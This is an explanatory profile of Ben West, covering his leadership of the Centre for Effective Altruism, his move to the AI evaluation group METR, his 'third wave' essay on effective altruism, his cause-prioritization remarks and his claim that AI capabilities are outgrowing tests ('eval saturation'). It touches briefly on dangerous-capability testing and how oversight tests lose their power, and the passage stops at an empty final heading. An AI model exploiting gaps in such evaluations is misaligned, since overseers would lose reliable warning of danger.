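# Ben West on effective altruism strategy and the priority of AI

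## Who is Ben West, and why did West move from CEA to AI evaluation?

Ben West is a software entrepreneur who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) on an interim basis from 2023 to early 2024 and then worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. West has written about effective altruism and AI for years, mostly in short posts and comments.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. They group the world's problems into "cause areas". The main ones are global health, animal welfare and AI safety, which is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Members often debate how to divide money and people between these areas, which they call cause prioritization. Some put AI safety first because they are longtermists, meaning they think improving the long-term future is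 a key moral priority.

CEA works on community building, which means recruiting, supporting and keeping people who act on EA ideas. It runs the movement's conferences, supports local groups and operates the EA Forum, the main public discussion site. Much of West's writing is on the Forum, a good part of it as "quick takes", the site's name for short informal posts.

In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX failed. Its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major EA donor, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The collapse cost the movement money and damaged its reputation. It also changed the job of running CEA, and within three months CEA needed a new leader.

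### From health software to CEA

West came to that job from the software business. According to METR's short staff page, *Ben West*, West was founder and chief technology officer of Health eFilings and founder and chief executive of Statistok. Other firms later bought both companies. West was also the software architect of an analytics platform that almost every major American healthcare organisation used, and sat on government committees on health care and interoperability (getting different record systems to exchange data). METR gives no dates.

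West's interests in business and altruism overlapped early. One of the older posts on West's Forum profile is titled "Entrepreneurship ETG Might Be Better Than 80k Thought". "ETG" is earning to give, which means taking well-paid work in order to donate the proceeds, and "80k" is 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in the movement.

West first attended an EA conference in 2014. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023), West recalled a conversation there about animal welfare and described people who thought the farmed animal movement had little to show for 40 years of effort and that vegetarianism might be dying out. West noted that since then, meat alternatives had reached almost every chain restaurant and companies had made more than 3,000 commitments on chicken welfare. West gave some of the credit to a local EA group of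 about ten core members, several of whom had gone on to run corporate welfare campaigns, work on meat alternatives, or join funders. West was plainly proud of them, and was most impressed that a handful of people in their early twenties had treated global problems as things they could solve.

Exactly when West joined CEA is unclear. By October 2022, West was posting on behalf of the Forum's moderators in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (West, 2021), a running page West opened in October 2021. West later recalled there that the moderation team had only three members, including West, when FTX declared bankruptcy.

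West kept thinking about founding companies during this period. In March 2022, West argued that people who want to learn should usually take a job instead of starting a project, because established employers match tasks to a person's skill level and provide mentors, while founders alternate between work that is far too easy and work that is far too hard. West, for example, had learned a lot about health insurance law that was of little use outside the startup. In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, West wondered publicly how much another company might earn. West found the data puzzling because second-time founders were more likely to successfully sell their company or take it public, yet they raised their first funding at lower valuations.

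### The 2023 change of leadership

CEA's executive director, Max Dalton, resigned in mid-February 2023. In *Transitioning to an advisory role*, Dalton (2023) explained that since November 2022 the job had shifted from building a team and a product, which Dalton loved, to handling journalists, stakeholders and lawyers at long and unpredictable hours. Dalton's mental health had suffered badly, and Dalton feared burning out with no handover in place.

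West stepped in at once as "Transition Coordinator". In a comment under Dalton's post, West explained that Dalton wanted to stop immediately, but choosing even an interim director would take some time. Until one was chosen, West would do the minimum needed to keep CEA running and would start the search for a successor. If things went well, West added, readers "shouldn't even notice that I'm here".

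On 4 April 2023 CEA announced West as Interim Managing Director. The boards of Effective Ventures UK and Effective Ventures US, the two charities that governed CEA, made the appointment, which was to last until a permanent director started. A prediction market among CEA staff forecast that this would happen in six months to a year.

West did not seem to be a candidate for the permanent post. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's notice, West wrote that CEA should have an executive director able to commit to four years or more, and that West did not "currently feel like I could make that commitment". West did not explain why the commitment should be that long or why West could not make it. Dalton's post had looked back over four years of work, so the figure roughly matches the previous director's tenure, but West did not draw the comparison.

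During the interim period, in June 2023, West published a post on a possible "third wave" of EA. In September, a week before Bankman-Fried's trial, West told Forum users that the moderation team had doubled to six and that CEA could now respond to news faster. In November, CEA announced that it expected to be $3.6 million short for 2024.

The search ended on 28 December, when West, Rose and colleagues (2023) announced the result on behalf of the two boards in *Zach Robinson will be CEA’s next CEO*. Robinson was already running Effective Ventures US and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes. The search committee had considered hundreds of people and used dozens of blinded work tests. When asked in the comments whether such a long process had been necessary, Dalton, who sat on the committee, conceded that it had taken too long and that Robinson had initially been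 among the five or ten most promising names. But Dalton doubted that a quicker decision would have brought Robinson in any sooner, given Robinson's commitments to Effective Ventures. Robinson took over in February 2024, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* confirms. By then West had been interim director for a little over ten months, well within the prediction market's range.

Dalton credited West, the leadership team and the staff with giving CEA "one of its best years ever." This was friendly praise from a former colleague, posted in a thread of congratulations.

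### The move to METR

West does not explain the move to METR in any post, comment or interview found so far. West's quick takes from 2024 cover topics such as a court ruling on farm investigations in Ontario, a tennis player's donations and a way to spare male chicks from slaughter, and none mentions a change of job. Only the sequence of events is known, and some of the dates are missing.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), formerly called ARC Evals, assesses whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments of their models.

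The earliest dated link between West and METR is a job advertisement, *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*, which West shared on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 June 2024 under the username Xodarap (Xodarap, 2024). The username is West's, as Xodarap (2025) published on LessWrong the same essay that West had just posted on the EA Forum, *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly than usual (yet)*. The advertisement suggests that West had joined METR by June 2024 but doesn't prove it, since people also share job notices for organisations they don't work for. If West had joined by then, the gap after the handover at CEA was at most four months.

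The evidence for 2025 is firmer. On 19 March, West posted to the EA Forum METR's paper on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR researcher David Rein told Filan (2026), in *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that West and Thomas Kwa co-led the project.

Around the time of the handover, West passed on METR's hiring notice, *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*, without personal comment. The notice was an employer's pitch to machine-learning engineers, so it doesn't establish West's own motive for the move. In it, METR argued that it is hard to put an upper limit on the risk from AI systems able to improve themselves. A system that could automate AI research might lead to a series of new dangerous capabilities faster than anyone could respond, so somebody needs tests that give warning beforehand. METR also held that, as an outside body, it could give regulators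 independent advice.

In the thread where West and colleagues announced Robinson's appointment, a commenter named calebp wrote that many CEA staff had become most concerned about risk from AI and wanted their work to focus on it, while little money was available for community work outside AI. Calebp did not say that West was one of those staff. In the same thread, West praised Robinson for insightful remarks on "principles-first" EA. When a reader asked what the phrase meant, West quoted a definition that was "close but not exactly the same" as West's own: a focus on people who want to improve the world impartially, with no prior assumption about, say, how soon powerful AI will arrive. Someone leaving because CEA did too little on AI might have praised a different quality, but West might also have avoided airing disagreements while welcoming a successor.

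The remark about four years is the closest thing to a stated reason for the move. It explains why West did not stay on as director, but not why West went into AI evaluation rather than, say, returning to business or taking a more junior post at CEA.

West's departure from METR is even less well documented. In the August 2025 essay on startups, West wrote about considering founding another company because some people had suggested "going back to earning-to-give". West hesitated because a startup usually takes six to ten years to reach a sale or a stock-market listing, which may be too long for a founder who expects AI to automate all human labour in less than ten. To find out whether AI was shortening the wait, West compared companies from the startup programme Y Combinator before and after the release of ChatGPT.

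AI did not seem to be making startups more valuable. Two years after the programme, companies from 2023 and later were worth $13.3 million on average, against $46.1 million for earlier ones. West put little weight on the averages, because the programme had begun to admit far more companies, and warned that high interest rates might be hiding a real benefit from AI. West advised founders to expect roughly the historical pattern, and remained hesitant.

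A commenter on the essay asked why anyone would want West to go back to earning money, given how much good West seemed to be doing at METR. West did not answer there. The commenter evidently believed West was still at METR in late summer 2025, so West probably left later.

METR now lists West as "Former Technical Staff", without a leaving date. West's current Forum profile reads "Formerly @ CEA, METR", then mentions the two startups, and lists no present employer. It is not known whether West went on to found another company.

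## How did West expect AI to change effective altruism?

In June 2023, four months after stepping in at CEA, West published "Third Wave Effective Altruism" on the Forum. West suggested that EA had already been through two distinct periods and that growing public worry about AI might be starting a third. The essay was part of EA Strategy Fortnight, a series of Forum posts that West described as partly a way to discuss EA's future. West took the word "waves" from feminism and adapted the idea of a third wave from William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement who made his own proposal about EA and AI in 2025.

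### Two waves and a possible third

West summarised the first two waves in a table:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2010 to 2017 | 2017 to 2023 |
| Main constraint | Money | Talent |
| Main call to action | Donate to effective charities | Change career |
| Main audience | Middle- and upper-class people | University students and people early in their careers |
| Flagship cause | Global health and development | Longtermism |
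| Major hubs, most important first | Oxford, San Francisco Bay Area, perhaps Berlin | San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, London, Washington, Boston |

The "main constraint" is whatever EA has too little of, and it largely explains the rows below it. A movement short of money asks well-off people to give, while one that has found large donors needs people to do the work, so it talks to students about their careers. West admitted the dates were somewhat arbitrary, and chose 2017 because the word "longtermism" was coined that year. The third wave's column contained only a start date of 2023 and question marks.

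West suspected that EA in 2023 was different from EA in mid-2022 because it had much less money and AI safety was becoming relatively mainstream. Funding had fallen because FTX had collapsed, markets in general were down, and Meta's share price had dropped. Dustin Moskovitz, the main backer of Open Philanthropy, co-founded Meta as Facebook. If forced to name a starting date for the change, West would pick 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments.

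West was unsure whether the concern about AI would last. *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, also attracted famous endorsers, but most of them faded away. If the concern did last, West expected a "qualitatively new regime" in which worry about AI was common, the press covered it heavily and AI safety experts might be included in important discussions. The field might also become less neglected. EA members usually favour problems that few other people work on, since an extra person or dollar should make more difference there. By that reasoning, AI safety could become a weaker choice for EA as it became more popular.

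West called the essay's table overly simplistic and pointed out that it omits animal welfare, which was West's own way into EA. West also warned that people often overestimate how unusual their own circumstances are. West was unsure what a third wave should look like or whether there would be one, and invited readers to reject the whole model.

### Three possible futures

West then sketched three forms a third wave might take. West called them "a few random ideas" and chose them to show how wide the range of possibilities was, without implying that they were the most likely outcomes.

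In the "politics and civil society" scenario, the public wants heavy regulation of AI, and the technical problems of making AI safe turn out to be relatively easy. Political will is the main constraint. EA therefore makes AI regulation its flagship cause and asks voters in the United States and Europe to vote and campaign. West's example of a typical project was a grassroots petition for a moratorium on AI. In a footnote, he credits MacAskill with the analogy that EA is to AI safety as the Quakers were to the abolition of slavery.

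In the "forefront of weirdness" scenario, AI safety goes mainstream, "spinning out" of EA, and the people in EA who were interested in it move on to subjects that still sound too strange for polite company. The main example is digital sentience, the question of whether computer programs could have experiences that matter morally. Another is acausal trade, the idea that agents with no means of communicating could still cooperate by reasoning about one another's choices. Progress is limited mainly by a lack of research, so EA calls on people to do more of it, and it keeps recruiting at universities.

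AI safety also spins out of EA in the "return to non-AI causes", but this time its advocates leave too. Those who stay go back to something like the first wave, in which money is short and EA asks middle- and upper-class people to donate. The flagship cause is animal welfare, though, rather than global health as in the first wave. West did not explain the switch.

Much of AI's effect on EA depends on whether AI safety still needs EA once everyone else cares about it. West asked readers to forecast similar questions, such as whether digital sentience would become "a thing" without EA's involvement.

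### Objections to the model

West's case for a third wave of EA rested partly on money being scarcer than in mid-2022, when FTX was still giving it away. West acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's shares had recovered since the first draft, and asked for someone to update the funding picture. A commenter replied that the American stock market was within 6% of its all-time high. Moskovitz's fortune was still about $7 billion below its peak, but the figures for GiveWell, Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can, which direct or encourage donations, had grown by between 1.5 and 3 times. The commenter would have bet that EA had more committed funding than it had for the first 70% or so of the second wave. Someone, presumably West, briefly thanked the commenter. These figures don't contradict the comparison with mid-2022, but if EA was richer than it had been for most of the second wave, a shortage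 of money is a poor reason to say that a third has begun.

Another commenter agreed that there was a third wave but dated it to about 10 November 2022. By then it was clear that FTX had misled its customers, and the team running its Future Fund, which made grants to longtermist projects, had resigned. The commenter thought EA had lost trust, prestige and potential allies as well as money. West replied that FTX had not greatly affected EA's public image, according to a study West had co-written. The commenter partly conceded this, but still thought the collapse had destroyed EA's view of itself as a rising force and would make allies harder to find, especially in politics. West agreed that the collapse was bad for EA.

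West's reply only covered the general public's opinion and didn't answer the commenter's points about morale and political allies. Someone else in the exchange developed the point about allies, arguing that few people had any opinion of EA in 2023, so surveys could not show what they would think once EA was backing AI regulation against large technology companies, which would have good reason to remind them of Bankman-Fried. West voiced a similar worry that November, after OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive and some commentators blamed EA. West wrote that animal welfare had until then been the only EA cause with a dedicated lobby against it. AI safety did not have one yet, but West expected stories about AI to differ from stories about malaria because some people had strong interests in how AI develops.

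In the model, EA also seemed to remain a single movement that occasionally lost a cause. One reader thought a break-up was likely enough to include in the table. The break-up could be friendly, since people drawn to weird research and people drawn to donating might each do better apart, or it could follow more scandals and a loss of faith in EA's central institutions. Another reader wanted to split the brand on purpose, with a separate community for each cause and EA teaching the general method.

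West had no firm view on whether EA should stay together or split. In a 2023 comment about the benefits of size, West noted that companies merge as well as split, and that investors often value corporations far larger than EA more highly whole than in pieces. West took this as some evidence for staying together, but guessed that the answer depended heavily on an organisation's structure and did not know whether EA had the right one. West did see a practical advantage of size in hiring, because most jobs in EA need a fairly rare skill combined with willingness to work on an unusual cause in a particular place, and very few people have all of these.

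A commenter who had read an earlier draft raised a more general doubt, that EA members might be overreacting to the news. People treat events as momentous because they fill the headlines for a few weeks, the commenter wrote, but also fail to react when the world really does change, as many did at the start of COVID. The commenter guessed that EA is too slow to notice changes in the world and too quick to follow changes of mood among its members and on its reading lists. The commenter saw decent evidence that AI safety was going mainstream, but thought attention might return to roughly normal and suggested checking how often it had done so in past cases. West had already pointed to one such case in a remark about *Superintelligence*. Someone else replied that EA itself had changed regardless, because funders were now paying for groups devoted to AI and members were doing far more policy and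 advocacy work than this person had seen before.

One reader outside the main hubs thought the scheme described EA's cutting edge and overlooked most of what it does. This reader argued that people elsewhere still tend to come to EA because of poverty and disease, and that there was plenty left to do, such as persuading governments to spend their aid budgets better. Another commenter thought that most EA funding still went to global health. This is consistent with West's table, because a flagship cause is the one a movement is known for and need not receive the most money. As another reader put it, old waves don't go away, "they just cease to dominate". The waves therefore describe what EA members talked about better than what they funded.

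Several people also questioned the boundary at 2017. One would have split the second wave in two, with a period focused on careers and talent before longtermism took over. Another recalled that the transition to the second wave had followed a deliberate strategic review at CEA, while events had forced the transition to the third. A third checked CEA's account from February 2017 and found that its stated reasons for reorganising, such as better coordination and a disappointing advisory service for rich donors, had little to do with careers or longtermism.

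One commenter argued that EA should avoid putting everything into what the third wave needed, since a fourth might need something else. The commenter compared this to a board game in which the scoring rules change about every seven turns and nobody announces the new ones straight away. A sensible player would keep a minimum supply of every resource, because any of them might suddenly matter.

### When people started to listen

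West returned to the subject on 19 November 2024 in a quick take titled "EA in a World Where People Actually Listen to Us", a name West had considered for the third wave. West's example was "Situational Awareness", a long memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published that June. Aschenbrenner argued that AI systems as capable as people could arrive within a few years and that the United States must stay ahead of China in building them.

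Some people in EA had long argued for keeping quiet about how powerful AI might become, in case talking about it set off an arms race. West used to find this "a bit silly and self important", because defence leaders were hardly going to change policy after listening to "some random internet charity nerds". West wrote that these leaders were now listening and changing policy, and hoped the changes would be for the better.

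West mentioned only the memo. People who replied soon began discussing a new report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Several people were appalled. Jan Kulveit thought it plausible that Aschenbrenner's memo alone had done enough harm to make EA's total impact negative. Kulveit thought EA was good at finding places where small actions have large effects, but had no good method for deciding what to do in those places and no reliable way of getting people of good character into them.

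Commenters disagreed about whether EA should answer for Aschenbrenner. One of them, JWS, gave evidence on both sides. Aschenbrenner had worked at FTX and at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to EA. He had once identified with the movement, and he thought that keeping advanced AI under control was among the world's most important problems. But many people in EA had criticised the memo, he now ran an investment firm focused on advanced AI, and JWS could not recall him identifying with EA recently. David Mathers replied that someone who had helped run the Future Fund was clearly in EA, or had left only very recently, though this did not make EA responsible for everything Aschenbrenner did. West did not take a side and said that the post made no strong claim about whether any individual counted as EA.

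The other dispute was over whether the memo had influenced the commission. Mathers asked for hard evidence and searched the report for Aschenbrenner's name without finding it, but acknowledged that this did not prove much. West did not answer. Michael Dickens went through the list of people who had testified and found only one organisation close to EA, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Neither of its two testimonies looked clearly for or against an arms race on a quick read. Dickens also thought that a commission that had listened to EA would have worried far more about losing control of AI and would never have recommended a race.

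Oliver Habryka was less sure that EA would have objected. Habryka had heard rumours that a good part of EA's policy world had been hawkish on China for years, and gave even odds that they were true. A commenter, AGB, remembered "we need to beat China" as a common argument in EA before ChatGPT. West's experience was different, and West suggested the reason might be more time spent around people who are very pessimistic about AI and see the race as a fight over who gets to eat a poisoned banana first. But West admitted that AGB's example, the blogger Scott Alexander, was fairly close to that crowd too.

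Two days after the original post, West offered a weaker version of the claim in its title. He suggested that people might be picking out EA's catchiest ideas and interpreting them to fit what they already believed, so that the result "only vaguely resembles what the median EA cares about". Even then, he thought, the world would be importantly different from one without EA. Dickens accepted this version, and it fits the evidence better than the original. Nobody in the thread showed that the memo had shaped the report, and a recommendation from an advisory body doesn't show that defence leaders changed policy.

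West mainly wanted people to choose between two futures for EA. A movement at the forefront of weird ideas can publish odd calculations about how much different animals matter without doing much harm. West thought EA might need to behave differently if its readers included "someone with access to the nuclear codes", and wanted more debate about which future was better.

### West's own review in 2026

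Sometime between late February and mid-October 2026, someone asked West how the forecast had turned out. West replied that "EA in a World Where People Actually Listen to Us" would have been a more accurate way of "titling this", so the question was probably posted under the original essay.

West thought it had been reasonably correct to treat the open letter as the moment when AI safety began to go mainstream. West had also listed a shortage of money as a sign of the third wave, but that point had held up badly, since many people who got rich from AI were now donating to EA causes.

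West thought that none of the three futures had really occurred. "Politics and civil society" came closest, because EA's work, especially on AI safety, increasingly involved the public. But the original sketch of that future had two conditions, that the public would have a strong appetite for heavy regulation of AI and that the technical problems would turn out to be relatively easy, and West did not think either had been met.

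West would now sum up EA as a signal of "depth of commitment, rather than stated beliefs". Large parts of society take it for granted that AI is dangerous, but very few people change careers, donate or make other sacrifices because of it. West expected that the people who make headlines as whistleblowers or give away large fractions of their income would still disproportionately be people familiar with EA causes such as malaria bednets. West saw the same gap between belief and action in animal welfare, where almost everyone condemns cruelty but almost no one acts on it. West thought something like the opposite had happened in global development, where fewer people now even claim to support foreign aid.

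West called this a "vibe" and gave no figures for it, though a few examples fit. In *All of Ben_West🔸's Comments + Replies*, West had earlier noted that some founders of a company, probably Anthropic, had pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied that all of them had. In 2024 West thanked Marcus Daniell, a tennis player who co-founded High Impact Athletes, for giving away half of a year's prize money. But committed people are easy to find within EA, and West did not compare them with people outside it who are just as worried about AI.

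People with ties to EA could be over-represented among whistleblowers because many of them went into AI, even if they are no more committed than their colleagues. A person usually has to work at an AI company, or close to one, to have anything to reveal, and EA spent much of its second wave urging people to change careers for the sake of the long-term future. To test whether commitment also plays a part, someone would have to compare employees of the same companies who were equally worried about AI, and see whether those with ties to EA more often resigned, spoke out or gave their money away.

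West predicts that people who make sacrifices will often turn out to know about EA. That could come true even if most people who know about EA never make sacrifices, so the prediction also doesn't show that knowing about EA signals commitment.

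## How much weight does West give AI safety against other causes?

West does not seem to have said what share of EA's money or people should go to AI safety. West has compared it with other causes only in passing, usually when answering a question, and has often warned that the answer was rough. Several of these remarks favour animals, which is a little surprising because West later took a job testing AI models.

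West's own donations are the closest thing to an allocation between causes. In *AMA: Ben West, former startup founder and EtGer* ("EtGer" means someone who earns to give), a question-and-answer thread from some time after FTX failed, a reader asked how West divided donations between causes. West's strategy was basically to "donate to the things where I disagree with OpenPhil" (Open Philanthropy), which resulted in "animals + downside-focused". West did not explain "downside-focused", but in EA it usually describes people who care most about preventing very bad futures, especially ones with suffering on a huge scale. Some of that work concerns AI, so the phrase doesn't exclude AI safety.

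The strategy only shows the direction in which West disagreed with Open Philanthropy. Someone who wanted most of EA's money to go to AI safety could still donate to animal causes if Open Philanthropy was already paying for the AI work. West had also distributed only about 20% of the money put aside after selling the company, so most of the donation choices were still to come.

In the same thread a reader asked how much more valuable earning to give had become since West first wrote about it. West offered some "low confidence takes":

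| Cause | Change in the value of earning to give | West's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Work on EA itself | 2 to 10 times | New AI safety donors found EA weird or too indirect |
| Farmed animal welfare | 2 to 5 times | Many of the most exciting organisations were for-profit |
| Global health and wellbeing | 1.5 to 3 times | Open Philanthropy might be cutting back |
| AI safety | 0.5 to 2 times | New donors had nearly replaced FTX, and direct work looked more promising |

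AI safety comes last in the table, but the table ranks changes in the value of a donation, not the causes themselves. One of West's reasons for the low figure was that people had better chances to work on AI safety directly, which West has since done. The figures are also out of date, because by 2026 West thought people who had got rich from AI were giving a lot to EA causes.

### Wild animals and shrimp

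West's most direct comparison is in a Forum comment, probably from late 2025. Someone had argued that EA should hold every cause area to the same standard of justification. West agreed, and mentioned feeling "notably less clueless" about wild animal welfare than about AI safety. "Clueless" refers to the worry that we can't justify preferring one action to another because we don't know their long-run effects. Wild animal welfare has a reputation for this problem, because helping one species can easily hurt others. West would have assumed that most people in AI safety felt the same way, but had not asked many of them or thought about it very deeply.

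Feeling less clueless about a cause is different from giving it priority. A person could be very unsure how to make AI safer and still put AI first because so much depends on it. That reasoning holds only if the person thinks the efforts are more likely to help than to harm, since higher stakes also make mistakes worse. West did not go into this.

West has made a different kind of case for small animals, based on scale. In a quick take, West looked for EA organisations that could plausibly claim to have improved more than a billion lives. One was the Shrimp Welfare Project, which estimated that the improvements it had pushed for affected 1.2 billion shrimp a year. Another was the Aquatic Life Institute, though West agreed with a reader that the source of some of its numbers was unclear. When someone objected to calling shrimp "individuals", West replied that the word was useful because it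 forced people to face the fact that work on small animals scales much further. People could choose moral weights that cancelled out the numbers, but West called this "a nontrivial philosophical assumption".

A moral weight is how much one animal's welfare counts compared with another's. For example, if a shrimp counts a thousandth as much as a chicken, 1.2 billion shrimp count as much as 1.2 million chickens, before adjusting for how much each animal's life improved.

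Oliver Habryka considered it a trivial assumption that animals with more neurons, or more complex ones, matter more, and thought almost everyone would find the opposite absurd. Habryka allowed that numbers might make up for the difference. West answered that almost nobody in America thinks people with more neurons have more moral value. Habryka called this "a hilariously unrepresentative datapoint", because neuron counts explain little of how people's experiences differ and strong social norms discourage such comparisons. West then raised the cases of fetuses and babies born without most of their brain, which had taken up far more time in West's university ethics courses than insects had.

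Habryka's last reply was that the dispute was about comparisons between species, which is correct. West's examples show that people don't apply a neuron rule consistently among humans, but someone can reject the rule for humans and accept it for shrimp. West's narrower claim still holds, because a person still has to pick a weight, and a small enough weight makes the 1.2 billion unimpressive. Neither of them mentioned AI safety. They compared kinds of animal work, not how many shrimp would equal a given reduction in risk from AI.

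AI could also disrupt animal advocates' plans, because those plans take a long time to work. In a 2026 comment, West recalled conversations about corporate commitments and government policy on animals, nearly all of which used a time horizon of at least ten years, and pointed to an analysis that projected the effects of chicken campaigns over 200 years. If AI transforms the economy within ten years, much of what these plans are meant to achieve could come too late or no longer matter.

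West thought slow plans could still make sense. In an earlier exchange with Seth Ariel Green, who tries to persuade people that animals matter, West accepted that AI might not have transformative effects for a long time, if ever. Plans that assume fast AI progress are often more speculative, so a slow plan can have the higher expected value even after a discount for the chance that AI makes it irrelevant. As a hypothetical example, suppose a slow campaign would do 10 units of good but only matters in the 30% of cases where AI progress is slow. Its expected value is 3 units. An AI project that would do 100 units of good, but only matters in the other 70% of cases and has a 2% chance of working, has an expected value of 1.4 units.

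Green admitted leaving out many "intermediate weird outcomes", which West apparently thought more likely than Green did. One example was a McDonald's with no human workers, and Green could not tell how that would affect campaigns for cage-free eggs.

### Can anyone tell which cause is best?

In 2026 West considered whether people should defer to "price signals" when choosing a cause. West did not define the term, but it presumably means how much funders or employers will pay for work on each problem. West's rough sense was that price signals are about as good as the cause prioritization of "the 80th percentile EA".

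West thought price signals would do about as well at cause prioritization as an EA member at the 80th percentile of time spent thinking about it. West's reason was that most members hardly think about the subject, and West guessed that about a week's thought would be enough to do better than price signals. West was happier to rely on them for choosing between organisations within a cause.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) put the starting package for technical AI safety research at some employers at around $1 million a year, including equity. By West's reckoning, such high pay is a reason to look at AI safety, but a week of thinking should count for more than pay.

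Thinking about a question for a week only helps if the question has an answer. The writer DiGiovanni has argued that we are never justified in preferring one action to another, apparently meaning on the basis of all their consequences, and a contest invited responses. West pointed out that a single example of one action being clearly better than another would refute this, and found it noteworthy that no entrant had tried to give one. West asked the philosopher Richard Chappell whether starting a nuclear war was meant as something that only a "radical skeptic" could fail to rule out.

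Besides an answer to the radical sceptic, West hoped to see someone defend the trade-offs EA members actually make, and suggested a new contest. If donating to the Shrimp Welfare Project is better than torture, does it follow that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, is better than misaligned AI? Even if it does, donors would still face the harder problem of choosing between projects that may or may not make alignment more likely.

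West's own argument borrowed from Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it needs a rule for when to stop searching and make a move. A critic called the rule a heuristic. West agreed, but replied that a theorem, Cantelli's inequality, supports it. The theorem limits how likely a quantity is to land far from its average, whatever the shape of the distribution.

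To use the theorem, a person must estimate how widely the possible outcomes vary, and West conceded that "some skepticism is warranted there". This is a bigger problem for AI than for chess, because programmers can test Stockfish over huge numbers of games, but nobody has observed a transition to highly advanced AI. An estimate of the spread for AI would therefore be mostly judgement.

West still thought the argument was progress, because it changes the question from whether expected values make sense to how large an action's advantage is compared with the uncertainty around it. Depending on those two quantities, a person should sometimes act and sometimes suspend judgement. This fits West's remark about wild animals, since it allows someone to be more clueless about one cause than another. West's reply gave no numbers for either cause.

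### How fast is AI moving?

In February 2026 West posted a quick take titled "The AI Eval Singularity is Near". West wrote that AI capabilities seemed to be doubling every four to seven months, while people's ability to measure them was growing much more slowly. West concluded that capabilities would at some point grow faster than anyone could measure them, and thought that point had more or less arrived in cybersecurity, AI research and development, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

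Doubling every seven months means growing a little more than threefold in a year, and doubling every four months means growing eightfold. The slower rate matches METR's research, which West co-led, on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. According to the introduction to *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert an hour. Seven months earlier that length had been about 30 minutes, and seven months before that, 15.

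West's evidence was a set of quotations about "eval saturation", which happens when models do so well on a test that it no longer shows how capable they are. One was about the ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do AI research and development. West later added a related remark by an OpenAI researcher. West thought the problem might be temporary, but noted that the people involved "seem pretty worried".

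Taken literally, West's definition doesn't depend on this evidence. If capabilities are growing faster than our ability to measure them, the singularity has already happened, even if the tests are still good. Saturation is more worrying because it means models have become too capable for the tests to measure.

The doubling premise is weaker than the evidence about saturation. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a Forum essay, disputes that anyone has a sound scale for AI capability. Progress curves steeply upwards when measured by task length, but is nearly a straight line on another common index. If capability rose in proportion to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. Without an agreed unit, it is hard to say what is doubling. The evidence about saturation doesn't have this problem, because a test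 that every new model passes is uninformative whatever the unit.

West has also asked whether the trend will last. Toby Ord, a philosopher then writing about the limits of making AI systems larger, told West that a noticeable slowdown was more likely from 2027 than in 2026. Ord added that METR's measurements might keep rising partly because companies were spending more on running each model.

Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among researchers who study AI progress, was more optimistic about testing. One speaker thought that benchmarks might be answering a shrinking share of people's questions about AI, but that the total amount they reveal was growing. This is compatible with West's worry, because a safety evaluator needs to know whether a model is too dangerous to release, and a lot of new information about other things won't help with that.

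Someone replying to West joked that the post supported a "pre-conceived belief" that nobody can reliably tell whether a model is catastrophically dangerous, and that developers should therefore stop building more powerful models until someone can. That conclusion follows only if the possible harm justifies waiting, and a reader could instead conclude that EA should fund better tests. West recommended neither a pause nor funding for tests in the summary.

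If capabilities are doubling this quickly, startups might be expected to grow faster. West had looked for signs of this in *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly than usual (yet)*, the 2025 essay on whether founding another company still made sense. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, had called its recent groups the fastest-growing in its history and credited AI. In West's data, however, only one of the 20 companies that grew most in their first two years after the programme came from 2023 or later, although such companies made up 16% of the total. An even spread would have put about three on the list. The comparison is weak evidence of a slowdown, because chance alone would produce one or none roughly one time in seven.

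A LessWrong reader objected that Tan was talking about weekly growth during the three-month programme, while West had measured valuations two years afterwards. Tan and West could both be right. West had also noted that the AI startups people talked about most, such as Anthropic and Cursor, had not been through Y Combinator.

West returned to the question in 2026 and again found little difference. When a reader named Dan challenged the new post, West planned to reply that the difference was not statistically significant, but first asked Claude Opus to check. Opus also found no significant difference in the measures West had posted. But after adjusting for age, it found that companies from after ChatGPT were worth 1.5 times as much on a log scale, which keeps a few giant companies from dominating the result. The p-value was 0.001, meaning a gap this large would rarely appear by chance. West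 changed the title to say that the companies weren't growing "much" faster.

The correction shows that newer companies are worth more for their age, but not that AI is the reason. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reported a far more dramatic change, with companies built around AI growing their recurring revenue at record rates. Walker looked at the revenue of AI companies and West at the value of Y Combinator companies in general, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. West acknowledged that the Y Combinator data conflicted with other sources, such as data from the payments company Stripe, and had not found a dataset that could resolve the conflict.

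West does not always play down AI's effect on business. When someone cited an MIT report to claim that AI fails to produce significant revenue for 95% of the businesses that adopt it, West replied that the successful 5% was a share of all companies, including those that had not adopted AI. West thought a fairer summary was that executives called about 80% of their language model trials successful.

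We can't infer much from the startup figures about how dangerous AI is, because a model could help someone build a weapon without raising the value of any startup. West did not use the figures to argue for or against AI safety.

### What could go wrong

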